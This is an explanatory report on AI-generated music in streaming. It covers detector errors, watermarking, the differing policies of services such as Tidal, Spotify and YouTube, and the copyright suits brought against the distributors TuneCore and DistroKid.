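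Different rules on AI also require detectors to establish different facts. In April 2026, TuneCore's owner, Believe, announced that it would use detection to block music made with unlicensed generators, even if AI was involved in only part of the production, according to *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. To enforce this, TuneCore needs to know which generator made a sound and whether the company behind it had licensed its training music. The pattern of peaks may identify the generator, but audio analysis cannot show whether the company had a licence.

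### Musicians labelled as AI

TuneCore refused to release *So Many Roads*, an album by the veteran Jamaican dancehall artist Papa Michigan, because its reviewers had found signs in one song, "Who Can Be Against Me", of AI tools trained on "datasets that are not properly licensed". Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026) reports that he appealed, described the song as entirely human and asked for a human moderator. He also posted a video showing the studio and the musicians who had played on the track. He then removed the song, and the rest of the album came out on 14 August. The newspaper doesn't report that TuneCore reversed its decision.

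In April 2026, the distributor TuneCore questioned whether *Pillars*, an EP by the American metal band Zao, involved generative AI. Zao had used TuneCore for more than ten years. 凤凰网 reports that the band at first couldn't reach a person who could explain the problem. The band published its recording sessions to show how it had made the music.

Evon Mullings, who runs the Jamaica Music Society, told the Gleaner that rejections like Papa Michigan's were becoming more common. He suggested supporting an appeal with video, detailed screenshots of the recording software or the raw stems. Stems are becoming weaker evidence because song generators can now produce the individual layers of an arrangement too. Unedited takes, with wrong notes and false starts, would be harder to fake, and dated video harder still. A singer who records at home may have neither, especially if she deletes old takes to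 save space.

Mullings also thought that drums locked exactly to the beat and heavy Auto-Tune could trigger detectors. This is plausible for a classifier trained on whole songs, and it is consistent with the complaints from electronic musicians. It doesn't explain false positives from a detector that looks only for upsampling peaks, since perfectly regular drums don't produce them. AI tools for separating or restoring old recordings are a likelier cause of those errors, because some use the same kind of upsampling layer as a generator's decoder. A musician could use one of these tools and honestly say that no AI had written or performed anything.

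Listeners also mistake human-made music for AI-generated music. Lee Neitzel, an American musician with more than 30 years' experience, asked 210 strangers about his new version of a song he had released in 2010, and about a tenth of the responses mentioned AI. The song is too old to have been written by a song generator, but that doesn't prove how he made the new recording.

These cases show that false accusations happen, but there are too few to estimate a rate. DistroKid's removals in October 2026 followed infringement claims, and nobody has shown that detector errors caused them, although Gouveia (2026) blames detection software in *The AI Purge Has Begun*.

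Two well-known generated acts, Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, went unlabelled on five services, including Deezer, according to *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026). The missing labels don't necessarily mean that detection failed, since Deezer's detector had already flagged many of Sienna Rose's recordings.

### Watermarks and provenance records

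Detection would require much less guesswork if generators marked their own songs with a watermark or a provenance record. A watermark is an inaudible pattern in the sound that matching software can read. A provenance record is a digitally signed file that accompanies the song and lists the tools used to make it.

| Method | What it needs | Who must cooperate | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|---|
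| Detector | Sample tracks, usually from each generator, and regular updates | Only the company running it | The track is human-made, altered or from an unfamiliar generator |
| Watermark | A hidden signal in every generated song and software to read it | The generator company | No readable mark from a participating generator |
| Provenance record | A signed history of the file | The maker of each tool, the distributor and the streaming service | Nobody made a record, or someone removed it |

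Watermarks should produce far fewer false positives than detectors. If a mark contained a random 32-digit binary code and the software required an exact match, about one in four billion unrelated recordings would match. The software would have to tolerate some damage to the code, which would make accidental matches more likely, though still rare. A watermark would also identify the generator, as TuneCore's policy requires.

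The main weakness of watermarking, as with a fingerprint database of generated songs, is that it depends on the cooperation of whoever generates the music. Suno could watermark every song it makes, but someone running an open-source model on their own computer could leave the watermark out. Processing the audio may also damage the watermark. Afchar and colleagues suggest that watermarks could stop most ordinary users from spreading unlicensed songs, but warn that the technique is "far from flawless". Most generated music seems to come from a few large companies, so watermarks on their songs alone would still cover much of the generated music Deezer receives.

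Watermarks and provenance records both leave open how to classify a partly generated song. If a singer records her voice over a generated backing track, a watermark in the backing could survive in the finished mix and make her performance look generated too. A provenance record could correctly list the voice as recorded and the backing as generated, but only if her recording software, her distributor and the streaming service all kept the record intact.

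Provenance records could also help musicians who don't use AI. If recording software signed each take as the singer made it, she could answer a false accusation without filming herself. But if services began to expect such records, musicians with old equipment or without approved software would look suspicious for not having them.

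## What streaming services do with generated tracks they have admitted

Detecting or declaring that a track is generated affects its uploader only if the streaming service has a rule for generated music. In early December 2026, Tidal was about to delete every fully generated track it could identify, while Spotify had no lower royalty rate for such tracks. Most other services had policies between these two.

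### What each rule costs an uploader

On a service with no minimum number of plays, a bulk uploader whose 1,000 generated songs get 150,000 plays a year earns about $600.

A label reduces the uploader's earnings only if it puts listeners off. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip generated music. If those people accounted for 40% of the plays and all skipped the songs, the uploader would be left with $360. But someone who has put on piano music to fall asleep isn't reading labels. A filter probably costs the uploader even less, because the people who switch it on are the least likely to have played the songs.

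Keeping tracks out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists hurts an anonymous uploader more than an act with a following, because listeners don't search for artists they have never heard of.

Labels, filters and recommendations don't affect bots, which play whatever their owner chooses. If 85% of the plays were fake and the service detected none of them, hiding the songs from every real listener would cost the uploader only $90 of the $600.

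A service that refuses to pay royalties takes away the whole $600. For someone who uploads only for royalties, this is as bad as a ban. A ban would be worse for Telisha Jones, because her listeners could still hear Xania Monet on a service that paid nothing.

### Nine services compared

| Service | Treatment of fully generated tracks | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Label, no recommendations or editorial playlists, no payment for fake plays; listener filter planned | 2025; filter due by the end of 2026 | Detection |
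| Spotify | Voluntary AI credits, badge for invented artists, no recommendations of songs a listener has flagged | Policy September 2025; badge announced August 2026 | Uploader's word; for badges, also Spotify's review |
| Apple Music | Tags for AI use in recordings, compositions, artwork and videos | March 2026 | Word of labels and distributors |
| YouTube Music | Label, fewer recommendations of low-quality AI music, no share of subscription money | Labels by October 2026; payment December 2026 | Detection, declarations and watermarks |
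| Amazon Music | Measures against deception, spam and impersonation only | In place by November 2026 | Not published |
| Tidal | Ban and deletion | From 9 December 2026 | Detection and metadata |
| Qobuz | Label, no recommendations | Detector launched early 2026 | Detection |
| SoundCloud | General commitment to act against slop, spam and fraud | Autumn 2026 | Not published |
| Bandcamp | Ban, including music made in substantial part by AI | January 2026 | User reports and a detector |

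The entries for Amazon Music, SoundCloud and Qobuz rely mainly on Giella's *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (2026). Deezer's rules come from Paul's *Deezer says 44% of daily uploads are AI-generated*, and the date for its filter comes from 中央社's *真人寫的歌也被下架？* (2026). Bandcamp's wording comes from Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026). The article also reports a ban on using AI tools to impersonate other artists "or styles", which, read literally, could cover a great deal of music.

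### Tidal's move from labels to a ban

Tidal tried milder measures first. On 29 June 2026, it announced that it would tag wholly generated recordings and stop paying royalties on them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. Listeners could also switch off tagged recordings in their settings.

Uploaders kept sending generated tracks to Tidal. *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) reports that 43% of the tracks delivered to Tidal in the 90 days before the ban were wholly generated, and that the share passed 60% on 6 November. This is probably because a distributor sends each release to dozens of services for one price, so leaving Tidal out saves the uploader nothing. A small service that stops paying for generated tracks can protect its own royalty pool, but it has very little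 influence over how much people upload, while Spotify would have much more.

Tidal now plans to delete about 29 million generated tracks by early 2027 and expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 a day. It has also barred distributors from delivering generated tracks. Of the 27 million already tagged in November, 94% came from Suno and 96% had received no plays in three months, which leaves about 1.1 million that people or bots had played.

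At 32 megabytes a song and two cents per gigabyte a month, storing one copy of all 27 million tracks would cost about $207,000 a year. The wasted server space that Houghton objects to is therefore a weak reason for a ban. Clearer search results and fewer impersonations are better reasons, and Tidal had already removed more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of using other artists' names.

Detection errors do more harm when a service bans generated tracks. Ircam Amplify, which supplies Tidal's detector, claims a false-positive rate below 0.02%. Streaming services held about 253 million tracks in 2025. If Tidal scanned that many and 27 million were generated, it would wrongly remove about 45,000 human-made recordings at a false-positive rate of 0.02%. Tidal could avoid many of these errors by exempting anything released before song generators existed.

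Tidal's *AI Policy*, in the version that preceded the ban, applied only to wholly generated recordings and acknowledged that a track that was 99% generated might go unlabelled. An uploader might therefore have avoided the rules by adding a little recorded guitar, as long as the detector picked it up. Tidal said it would extend its rules to "substantially" generated recordings as detection improved, a standard Bandcamp already uses.

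Tidal's policy was also awkward for musicians who use some AI. It offered an appeal to people whose track Tidal had wrongly tagged and who "did not use AI to create the recording". A singer with a generated backing track has a good case that her song is not wholly generated, but she couldn't truthfully say she made the recording without AI.

### YouTube's split between subscriptions and advertising

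YouTube is cutting payment for fully AI tracks without removing them. On 4 December, Diab (2026), who runs YouTube's business with record companies, announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that the company was starting to exclude these tracks from subscription payouts. They can still earn advertising money, and musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song keep both kinds of income, according to Constantin (2026), in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*.

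The sums are probably small. YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025. If generated tracks had the same share of paid plays on YouTube as on Deezer, they would have received between $13 million and $39 million of that, only partly from subscriptions. Diab declined to tell the Financial Times how much AI music YouTube holds, but said the financial effect on artists had not been significant so far.

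YouTube also began offering artists a tool that scans for AI imitations of their singing voices. An artist who joins can ask YouTube to remove a match or leave it up. The tool would help a singer whose voice someone had cloned, though it wouldn't have found the fake Lathe of Heaven single.

### Spotify's badge for invented artists

Spotify labels AI performers more readily than AI-generated recordings. Its "AI Persona" badge, which it began rolling out in September 2026, marks profiles that present an invented person as an artist. The badge appears on the artist page, in search results and beside tracks in playlists. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the badge is about identity, "not about how the music was made". Uploaders can declare a persona, and Spotify also reviews whether a profile's name, identity or images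 seem to be AI-generated.

Under this rule, an invented singer with a generated portrait should get a badge, but someone who releases 1,000 Suno songs under their own name and photograph does not. The badge helps listeners who want to know whether they could ever see the artist perform, but is much less useful to those who want to avoid generated music.

Listeners can also flag generated songs so that Spotify stops recommending those songs to them (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*). But they first have to recognise a song as generated, and few people in Deezer's test could.

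Spotify's widely quoted removal figures are weak evidence of how it treats AI-generated tracks. Spotify said the 75 million tracks it deleted were spam, although Giella describes them as AI tracks.

### Why an uploader may leave the AI fields blank

Spotify's AI credits and Apple's tags both start with a form. The uploader tells the distributor whether AI produced the vocals or instruments or helped with post-production, the three areas covered by the DDEX disclosure standard. The distributor copies the answers into the message it sends with the release, and the service decides what to display. Neither needs to know first-hand how the song was made. A record company that delivers its own music fills in the fields itself.

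Apple asks for more detail. Briefly's *Apple Music doesn't want to trick you with AI songs* reports that labels and distributors must tag a release when AI generated a "material portion" of the recording, composition, artwork or video. It may be unclear whether one generated string part counts as material. Briefly says the tags are required from March 2026, whereas PYMNTS's *Tidal Eliminates Royalties for Fully AI-Generated Music* reports that they will eventually become mandatory. Gadget Hacks repeats Engadget's observation that Apple had "no apparent enforcement mechanism", but Apple had its own detector by April and could compare its results with the tags.

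Spotify promised not to demote tracks whose uploaders declare AI use. But the distributor normally sends the same information to every service, and the others have made no such promise. Tidal will reject a release whose metadata identifies it as wholly generated, and YouTube uses declarations to help decide which tracks lose subscription money. Uploaders who answer one form honestly could therefore lose income from both Tidal and YouTube. Distributors could send the declaration only to some services, but the common format was created so that they wouldn't have to prepare information separately for each one.

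On a service that pays nothing for declared tracks, the uploader with 1,000 songs would earn nothing by declaring them. If the uploader said nothing, the songs would earn $600 a year with no detector. With a detector that caught 99% of them, the ten that got through would earn about $6. The uploader therefore loses nothing by staying silent unless the service or distributor also punishes false answers, for example by closing the account. With that many songs and that detection rate, the uploader would almost certainly be penalized. The penalty would also be harsh on a musician whose work was wrongly flagged, so it would need a proper appeal.

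Some people leave the fields blank without meaning to hide anything. A producer who used AI to clean up an old vocal, for example, may not think of the result as AI music. In July 2026, a coalition led by IFPI and the RIAA, the American record companies' trade body, proposed two labels, one for fully generated music and one for AI-assisted music, according to Clubic's *Des labels IA bientôt sur Spotify, Apple Music et les plateformes* (2026). Two shared labels would make disclosure easier than Apple's four categories and a separate set of Spotify credits do, but they would not give dishonest uploaders any new reason to disclose truthfully.

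### The leaked label study

On 7 December 2026, The Guardian reported on a leaked study by one of the three major record companies, which it did not name. The study found generated tracks with millions of plays that carried no AI label on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify or YouTube. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) reports that a release could have an AI label on one service and none on another. The examples included Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue. The study rated Deezer the most consistent of the five.

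Neither Houghton nor Anadolu Ajansı's *The Guardian*, a second account of the story, gives the number of tracks examined or explains how the company chose them, so readers cannot calculate how often labels are missing. A record company looking for failures would naturally start with famous generated acts, and it might not count tracks the services had labelled correctly.

The services mostly accepted the newspaper's examples, which makes their replies better evidence. YouTube added labels to the tracks the newspaper had pointed out. Deezer said uploaders can use tools to remove the traces its detector looks for, and it expected a future update to catch these cases. Spotify said it labels AI personas only if listeners might mistake them for humans, but acts that presented themselves as human still had no label when the story was published.

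Houghton reports that Apple was asking the record labels and distributors involved to review the tracks and add tags, but Anadolu Ajansı reports that neither Apple nor Tidal would say whether it would tag the tracks. Both accounts could be accurate, since Apple could ask distributors for tags without promising to add them itself if a distributor refused. Apple's tagging would then still depend on disclosure by companies that had already failed to tag the tracks.

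Spotify also told The Guardian that it does not promote AI-generated music in its algorithms or playlists. This seems to conflict with its promise not to demote declared AI tracks, unless "promote" means giving them extra exposure. If Spotify does keep them out of recommendations, as Deezer does, uploaders have another good reason not to declare them.

The study's owner has an obvious interest in the result, because generated tracks compete with the majors' recordings for plays. Music executives had spent months lobbying YouTube to drop generated tracks from subscription payouts, Constantin reports, and they pressed Spotify to do the same. The major labels also want generated songs kept out of charts around the world, according to *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned* (Tate, 2026). In the second Ipsos survey, 60% of streaming users agreed that fully generated tracks should not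 appear in major charts alongside human-made ones, Wendel reports. An embarrassing leak helps the record companies' campaign, but the AI labels were still missing from the tracks.

### Do services gain from cheap music?

Under pro-rata payment, Spotify keeps the same share of revenue whether listeners play a generated track or a singer's. Generated music therefore doesn't automatically save Spotify money, though some critics suspect that streaming services tolerate such music for that reason. Spotify would gain directly only if it paid a lower rate for some tracks than for others.

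The journalist Liz Pelly reported that Spotify had done this with another kind of music. Her article *The Ghosts in the Machine* (Harper's Magazine, December 2024) described an internal programme called Perfect Fit Content. Production companies supplied background music on terms cheaper for Spotify, and a Spotify team worked to get it onto playlists. By 2023, according to Pelly, it made up nearly all the music on more than 150 playlists, including "Deep Focus" and "Cocktail Jazz". Human musicians recorded the tracks, which often appeared under invented names.

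This might be worth the trouble for Spotify. If it got such music at a 30% discount and the music made up 10% of all plays, Spotify would save 3% of its recording royalties, or about $240 million a year on a total of roughly $8 billion. The 30% and 10% figures are invented, but the savings would be meaningful even if both were much smaller.

Spotify denied to Pelly that it had encouraged staff to add this music to playlists. In 2017, after reports about fake artists, it had said that it never created any, owned no rights in the music and paid royalties on everything in its playlists. Pelly's account directly contradicts the denial about staff but is compatible with the 2017 statements, because an outside company can own a recording and receive royalties at a lower rate. Pelly relied on former employees and internal messages, which are decent evidence, though outsiders can't check them.

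Pelly's reporting is relevant to generated music because it suggests that Spotify had a motive and a method for filling playlists with inexpensive tracks by unknown names. It doesn't show that Spotify pays less for a Suno song delivered by DistroKid than for a singer's home recording from the same distributor, or that the suppliers of those tracks used song generators. If the suppliers started using them, Spotify could gain a financial interest in generated background music, and its policy of labelling personas rather than recordings would deserve more suspicion.

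Streaming services can earn from AI in other ways. Houghton notes that Spotify has signed licensing deals that will let subscribers make AI remixes. Kołodziej (2026), in *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion*, asks whether the company is making money from one distortion while guarding against another. YouTube keeps a share of the advertising revenue from generated songs, so its new rule does not reduce that income. Neither arrangement proves that a service wants mass uploads, most of which attract no listeners and therefore no advertising.

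### Judging the music or the tool

Spotify makes the main case for neutrality on AI use. Sam Duboff, who leads its marketing and policy work for the music business, called AI use "a spectrum, not a binary", according to the Australian trade publication The Music Network. On this view, a service should act against mass uploads, duplicates, impersonation and very short tracks whether or not AI made them, and otherwise let musicians choose their tools. Spotify says it hopes AI production tools will make artists more creative.

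One strength of the argument is that neutral rules would penalise someone who cut human-made recordings of rain into 31-second tracks, but not a poet who used Suno to turn her own lyrics into a few songs and did less damage to the royalty pool. Another is that services wouldn't have to decide exactly how much AI is too much, which they can't do reliably with any detector.

Tidal and YouTube base their approach on the purpose of royalties. In June, Tidal wrote that its priority was to pay for works "directly produced, written, and performed by people", as quoted in 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*. Diab similarly wrote that subscription money "should benefit the people who make the music". Robert Andersen, who runs Tidal, added that musicians shouldn't find their work "buried under tracks no one asked for". Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive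 who campaigns on copyright, told The Guardian that services were being "very permissive" and relied too heavily on uploaders to disclose their use of AI.

Supporters of separate treatment can accept that some generated songs are good and still object to paying for them from the same royalty pool, because a person who needs a week to record one song can't match the output of someone who makes hundreds in that time. A service that treats all music alike could reply that drum machines and home studios also let some musicians produce more than others. But the gap is far larger with generated music, and a spam filter won't catch a patient uploader whose tracks each get a few real plays.

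Much of the disagreement is about whether writing a prompt or a lyric makes someone one of "the people who make the music". Jones has a better claim than someone who typed "sad country song", but a rule based on the recording alone treats them the same. YouTube's approach seems the most defensible compromise, because the songs stay available and earn money from advertising, while listeners' subscriptions go to other music. It still depends on YouTube identifying the tracks correctly.

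### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its main transparency duty on the companies that make generators. Article 50 requires a provider such as Suno to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as artificially generated. The marking must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt, which would cover some software for cleaning up a human recording.

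This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

People who use a generator professionally have a narrower duty: they must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A cloned voice of a famous singer would normally qualify. An invented singer such as Sienna Rose probably wouldn't, because she doesn't resemble anyone real. If the work is evidently creative, they need only disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment, so a line in the credits may be enough.

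Article 50 does not require a streaming service to read the generator's mark or show listeners a label merely because it hosts the track. Spotify could display a Suno song with no AI credit even if Suno complied fully. The marks would still make it easier for services to check uploaders' declarations, at least for songs from companies that comply and files that nobody has tampered with.

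## Who is legally answerable for what distributors deliver

Streaming services can decide whether to label, demote or ban generated music, but copyright law leaves them and distributors less choice. If someone uploads another person's recording, the owner can sue the uploader, the distributor that delivered it and the service that played it. The uploader is the most obviously at fault but often the hardest to find, and the major record companies earn much of their money through the services. Since 2024, Universal has sued two of the largest open distributors in US federal courts.

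### Direct, contributory and vicarious infringement

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy a recording and distribute the copies. Anyone who does so without permission infringes directly, even if they thought they had permission.

Suppose a stranger speeds up the singer's home recording and uploads it under another name. The stranger has infringed directly. The distributor's servers then copy the file and send it to dozens of services, but many courts hold a company directly liable only if it did the copying itself. Under that rule, a shop isn't a direct infringer when a customer copies a book on its self-service photocopier. A distributor does more than the shop, because it attaches codes, delivers the file under its own contracts and collects the royalties, but software carries out most of those steps without anyone at the company choosing the song.

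Contributory infringement means helping someone else infringe. A company is vicariously liable, whether or not it knew of the infringement, if it could have stopped it and profited directly from it.

The copyright owner can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. Boles gives the range as $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A distributor could therefore owe thousands of dollars for a sped-up copy that earned $4.

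### Whether the safe harbour covers a distributor

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects companies that host their users' material from damages for infringing files they didn't know about. To keep this "safe harbour", a host must remove a file promptly after a valid notice or once it learns that the file infringes, and must close the accounts of repeat infringers. It doesn't have to search for infringement, but it loses the protection if it can control the infringing activity and profits directly from it.

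YouTube is the best-known example of such a host. A distributor also stores its customers' files, but it sends copies to other companies and licenses those companies to play the music. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the safe harbour covers more than storage, including converting users' videos and playing them back. The court did not decide whether it also covered YouTube's licensing of videos to outside companies such as Verizon, which is closer to what a distributor does.

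UMG Recordings seems to have written its complaint against Believe, TuneCore's owner, expecting a safe harbour defence. It alleged that Believe delivered music through feeds that technical staff on both sides had to set up, not as an ordinary user of each service. It also alleged that Believe had "absolute control" over what it accepted and kept a percentage of the royalties. If all of that is true, Believe would have had trouble claiming the safe harbour. DistroKid has a better argument about profit because it charges a flat fee, but it also holds each file before delivery and can refuse to send it.

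### What Cox v. Sony changed

Cox Communications, an internet provider, received more than 160,000 notices about customers infringing copyright, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Sony and other copyright owners won a billion-dollar verdict against it. On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that Cox was not contributorily liable, in an opinion by Justice Thomas (SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*).

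A provider is now contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a copyright owner can show this intent in two ways: the provider encouraged the infringement, or it sold a service tailored to infringement. Cox had done neither. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*, it had banned infringement in its contracts, sent warnings and closed some accounts. The Court wrote that "mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe is insufficient".

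For decades, lower courts had accepted claims based on knowledge (Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026)). Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but argued that other forms of indirect liability should survive (AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026)).

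The Cox ruling helps open distributors. Millions of musicians use DistroKid to release their own music, so Universal would struggle to show that the service is tailored to infringement. It would instead need evidence that DistroKid encouraged people to upload other artists' recordings. Universal could argue that Cox only carried its customers' internet traffic, whereas DistroKid delivers particular tracks and collects money for them.

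*Cox* doesn't affect direct infringement, so a distributor's liability may now depend largely on whether it or its customer does the copying. The Supreme Court also didn't decide the vicarious claim, which the appeals court had already rejected because Cox's customers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. DistroKid, which also charges a flat fee, could use the same reasoning, but a distributor that takes a percentage of royalties could not.

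Under the old rule, a distributor that checked more carefully also gave its opponents more evidence to use against it. UMG Recordings, for example, cited Believe's fingerprinting and monitoring of song titles as evidence that Believe knew about infringement. After *Cox*, checking carries less legal risk. Learning of a problem and doing nothing also carries less risk, at least if a court treats the customer as the one who made the copies.

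### Universal v. Believe and TuneCore

Universal, ABKCO and Concord sued Believe and TuneCore in New York in November 2024 for at least $500 million. Reaching that sum at the maximum of $150,000 per work would take about 3,300 recordings.

The case was about the altered copies of hits released under misspelt versions of stars' names. The misspellings were easy to spot, but that doesn't show that anyone at Believe looked at them.

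The YouTube disputes are better evidence of what Believe knew. UMG Recordings listed five tracks that Believe kept supplying to other services after giving up its claim to them on YouTube. One was a version of Aqua's "Barbie Girl" credited to DJ Concito, which was still on Spotify, TikTok, YouTube Music and Apple Music. By then Believe had at least been told that someone else claimed the recording. But according to the complaint, Believe didn't contest the other side's claim in many such disputes. An automated system could let a claim lapse that way without anyone deciding who owned the song.

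The plaintiffs also alleged that Believe chose a filter that missed many copies other methods caught, and that it kept accepting music from customers who had already supplied a lot of infringing material. The second allegation would be especially damaging if true, because identifying a repeat offender requires no judgement about sound.

The parties settled in April 2026, a few weeks after *Cox*. That month, Believe announced that it would block music from unlicensed generators. The settlement terms are undisclosed, so it is unclear whether the ruling lowered the price of the settlement or whether Universal asked for the new policy.

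### Universal v. DistroKid

Universal sued DistroKid in Delaware on 15 September 2026. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music Group verklagt DistroKid*, lists five claims. One alleges deceptive trade practices under Delaware law. The other four allege direct infringement and, as a fallback, indirect infringement. Universal pleads each of these separately for newer recordings and for those made before 1972, which a different section of the law protects.

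The infringement claims resemble those against Believe. Universal says it has found nearly 2,000 infringing recordings and lists 1,000 of them in exhibits. They include altered versions that reuse the title and cover of hits such as Sam Smith and Kim Petras's "Unholy", and long mixes containing unlicensed excerpts from Hanson and Ja Rule. Universal also alleges that DistroKid gives up disputed tracks on YouTube, Meta and TikTok but leaves them on other services because it has no system for checking them there.

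The deceptive-practices claim covers generated music. Universal alleges that DistroKid presents its catalogue as authorised music made by people while delivering undisclosed AI tracks in bulk. Its examples are accounts with more releases than any musician could record:

| Account | Tracks in twelve months | Average per day | Unedited Suno output, according to Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lofi Chill | 4,562 | 12.5 | – |
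| Chill Flow Radio | 1,901 | 5.2 | Over 97% |
| Mellow Vibes Radio | 1,615 | 4.4 | Over 98% |

These accounts together released 8,078 tracks in a year, while DistroKid delivered nearly 12 million tracks to one service in six months. The examples show what DistroKid let through, but they are too small a share of its deliveries to show how typical such tracks are.

Universal also describes uploaders who attached the ISRC of a genuine recording to a different track. In one case, a track called "Juice Newton" carried the ISRC of a recording by the singer Juice Newton. Reusing a code this way could send plays or royalties to the wrong recording. A distributor could catch it by checking whether another artist already uses the code.

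Boles reports that Universal stressed the suit "is not about" clearly labelled AI music. On that theory, Lofi Chill could have lawfully released the same 4,562 tracks if DistroKid had said how they were made. Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'* quotes the phrase "AI-slop pipeline" from the suit, but this complaint is much narrower than that phrase might suggest.

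### Copied recordings and generated ones

Universal needs two kinds of claim because US copyright in a recording covers only the actual sounds. The law expressly allows someone to make a new recording that imitates an old one, however closely.

| What the uploader releases | Does it infringe copyright in a recording? | Other possible claims |
|---|---|---|
| A sped-up copy of a hit | Yes, unless licensed | Trade mark, if it misuses the artist's name |
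| A generated song with a new melody | No, if it contains no copied audio | Deceptive practices, if someone misrepresents how it was made |
| A generated song with a borrowed melody | No, if it contains no copied audio | The songwriter's copyright |
| A generated imitation of a star's voice | No, if it contains no copied audio | State laws on voices, such as Tennessee's |
| A generated backing mixed with a sample of a real recording | The sample may | Depends on what else the song borrows |

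If a company trained a music generator on Universal's recordings without permission, Universal's claim over that training is against that company. A distributor that delivers a song made with the generator doesn't copy the recordings used to train it.

The 1,000 listed recordings therefore account for the whole $150 million that DistroKid could owe in statutory damages. Delaware's deceptive-practices law mainly lets a court order a company to stop a deceptive practice, so Universal could win its claim over the Lofi Chill tracks and still collect little or no money. But an order to identify AI-generated music or describe the catalogue differently could change DistroKid's business more than a payment would.

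### DistroKid's motion to dismiss

DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case on 4 December. Boles reports six main arguments.

DistroKid says Universal sued "to hobble DistroKid's superior value proposition". Universal owns competing distributors, so this may be partly true, but a competitor can still enforce its copyrights.

DistroKid also denies that its filtering is inadequate and says Universal found only five cases in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that services had not flagged. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so a dispute about how well the filters work would be resolved later. Damages would depend on the number of works, ranging from $3,750 to $750,000 for five and from $750,000 to $150 million for 1,000.

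The five cases seem to involve tracks that one service had disputed and others hadn't. DistroKid's argument implies that it only has to act on each service's own reports. That position is weak if DistroKid had already accepted that it lacked the rights, because it would lack them on every service. To keep a safe harbour, it would also have to act on what it had learned from YouTube.

The third argument is that DistroKid charges a flat fee, so it earns nothing extra from extra uploads. This would be a good defense against a vicarious claim, and may be why Schwarzkopp's list doesn't include a separate vicarious claim. It isn't a defense against a direct claim, because copying without permission is infringement even if nobody profits from it.

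Fourth, DistroKid argues that Universal, with about 35% of the recorded-music market, would gain more from inflated plays than a distributor would. This argument holds only if the inflated plays are of Universal's own music. If a service has 100 real plays, 35 of them Universal's, ten fake plays of other people's tracks would cut Universal's share of the royalty pool from 35% to about 32%. If the fake plays were spread across all music in proportion to real plays, its share would stay at 35%.

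The fifth point is that Universal's own distributors, CD Baby, FUGA and Soundrop, would face the same objections. If they do, that might help show that DistroKid's practices were normal and misled nobody in the trade, but it would not give DistroKid permission to distribute Universal's recordings.

DistroKid says the suit concerns a small number of its roughly four million users. Nobody outside the company can check how small that number is, because Universal searched mainly for its own music and could list only what it found.

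The deceptive-practices claim looks like the weaker half of Universal's case. Deezer, Apple and Tidal run their own detectors and know that a large share of deliveries is AI-generated, so they can hardly have believed that distributors supplied only human-made music. The slogan "Artist first, always" is too vague to be a factual promise. DistroKid's rule against mass-generated spam is more specific, and an account that released 12 tracks a day appears to break it. But failing to enforce a rule isn't necessarily deception. Universal would need to show that DistroKid knew about such accounts and kept them while telling others it didn't allow them.

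Universal's reply is due on 15 January 2027, and DistroKid's next brief is due on 5 February. A ruling on the direct claim would be the most useful one for other distributors, who still don't know whether a court will treat automated delivery as copying by the distributor.

### The October 2026 removals

DistroKid said only that it removed "a very small number" of recordings in response to Universal's claims. Universal says it identified nearly 2,000. Removing all of them would take out about 0.01% of a catalogue of 20 million, so DistroKid's description could be accurate even if the removals affected many musicians.

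DistroKid removed the 2022 album *Mellowdrama* by Josh Sahunta, a singer-songwriter in Nashville, who found out when a friend asked why he had taken it down. ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that DistroKid had also flagged his account and frozen his royalties. Customer support eventually told him that the album, which he says he wrote and recorded himself, had been flagged for infringement, but not whose recording he had supposedly copied or who had complained.

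According to Houghton, many notices to other musicians listed only "Universal Music Group" and offered no way to dispute the claim. McGwire, who lost six songs, said he heard nothing from DistroKid until he contacted the company. Jesse Cannon, a producer, told The Verge that artists should have received a warning and a chance to respond. He added that former employees had told him DistroKid saw customer service as a waste of profits, but this account is second-hand and hard to check.

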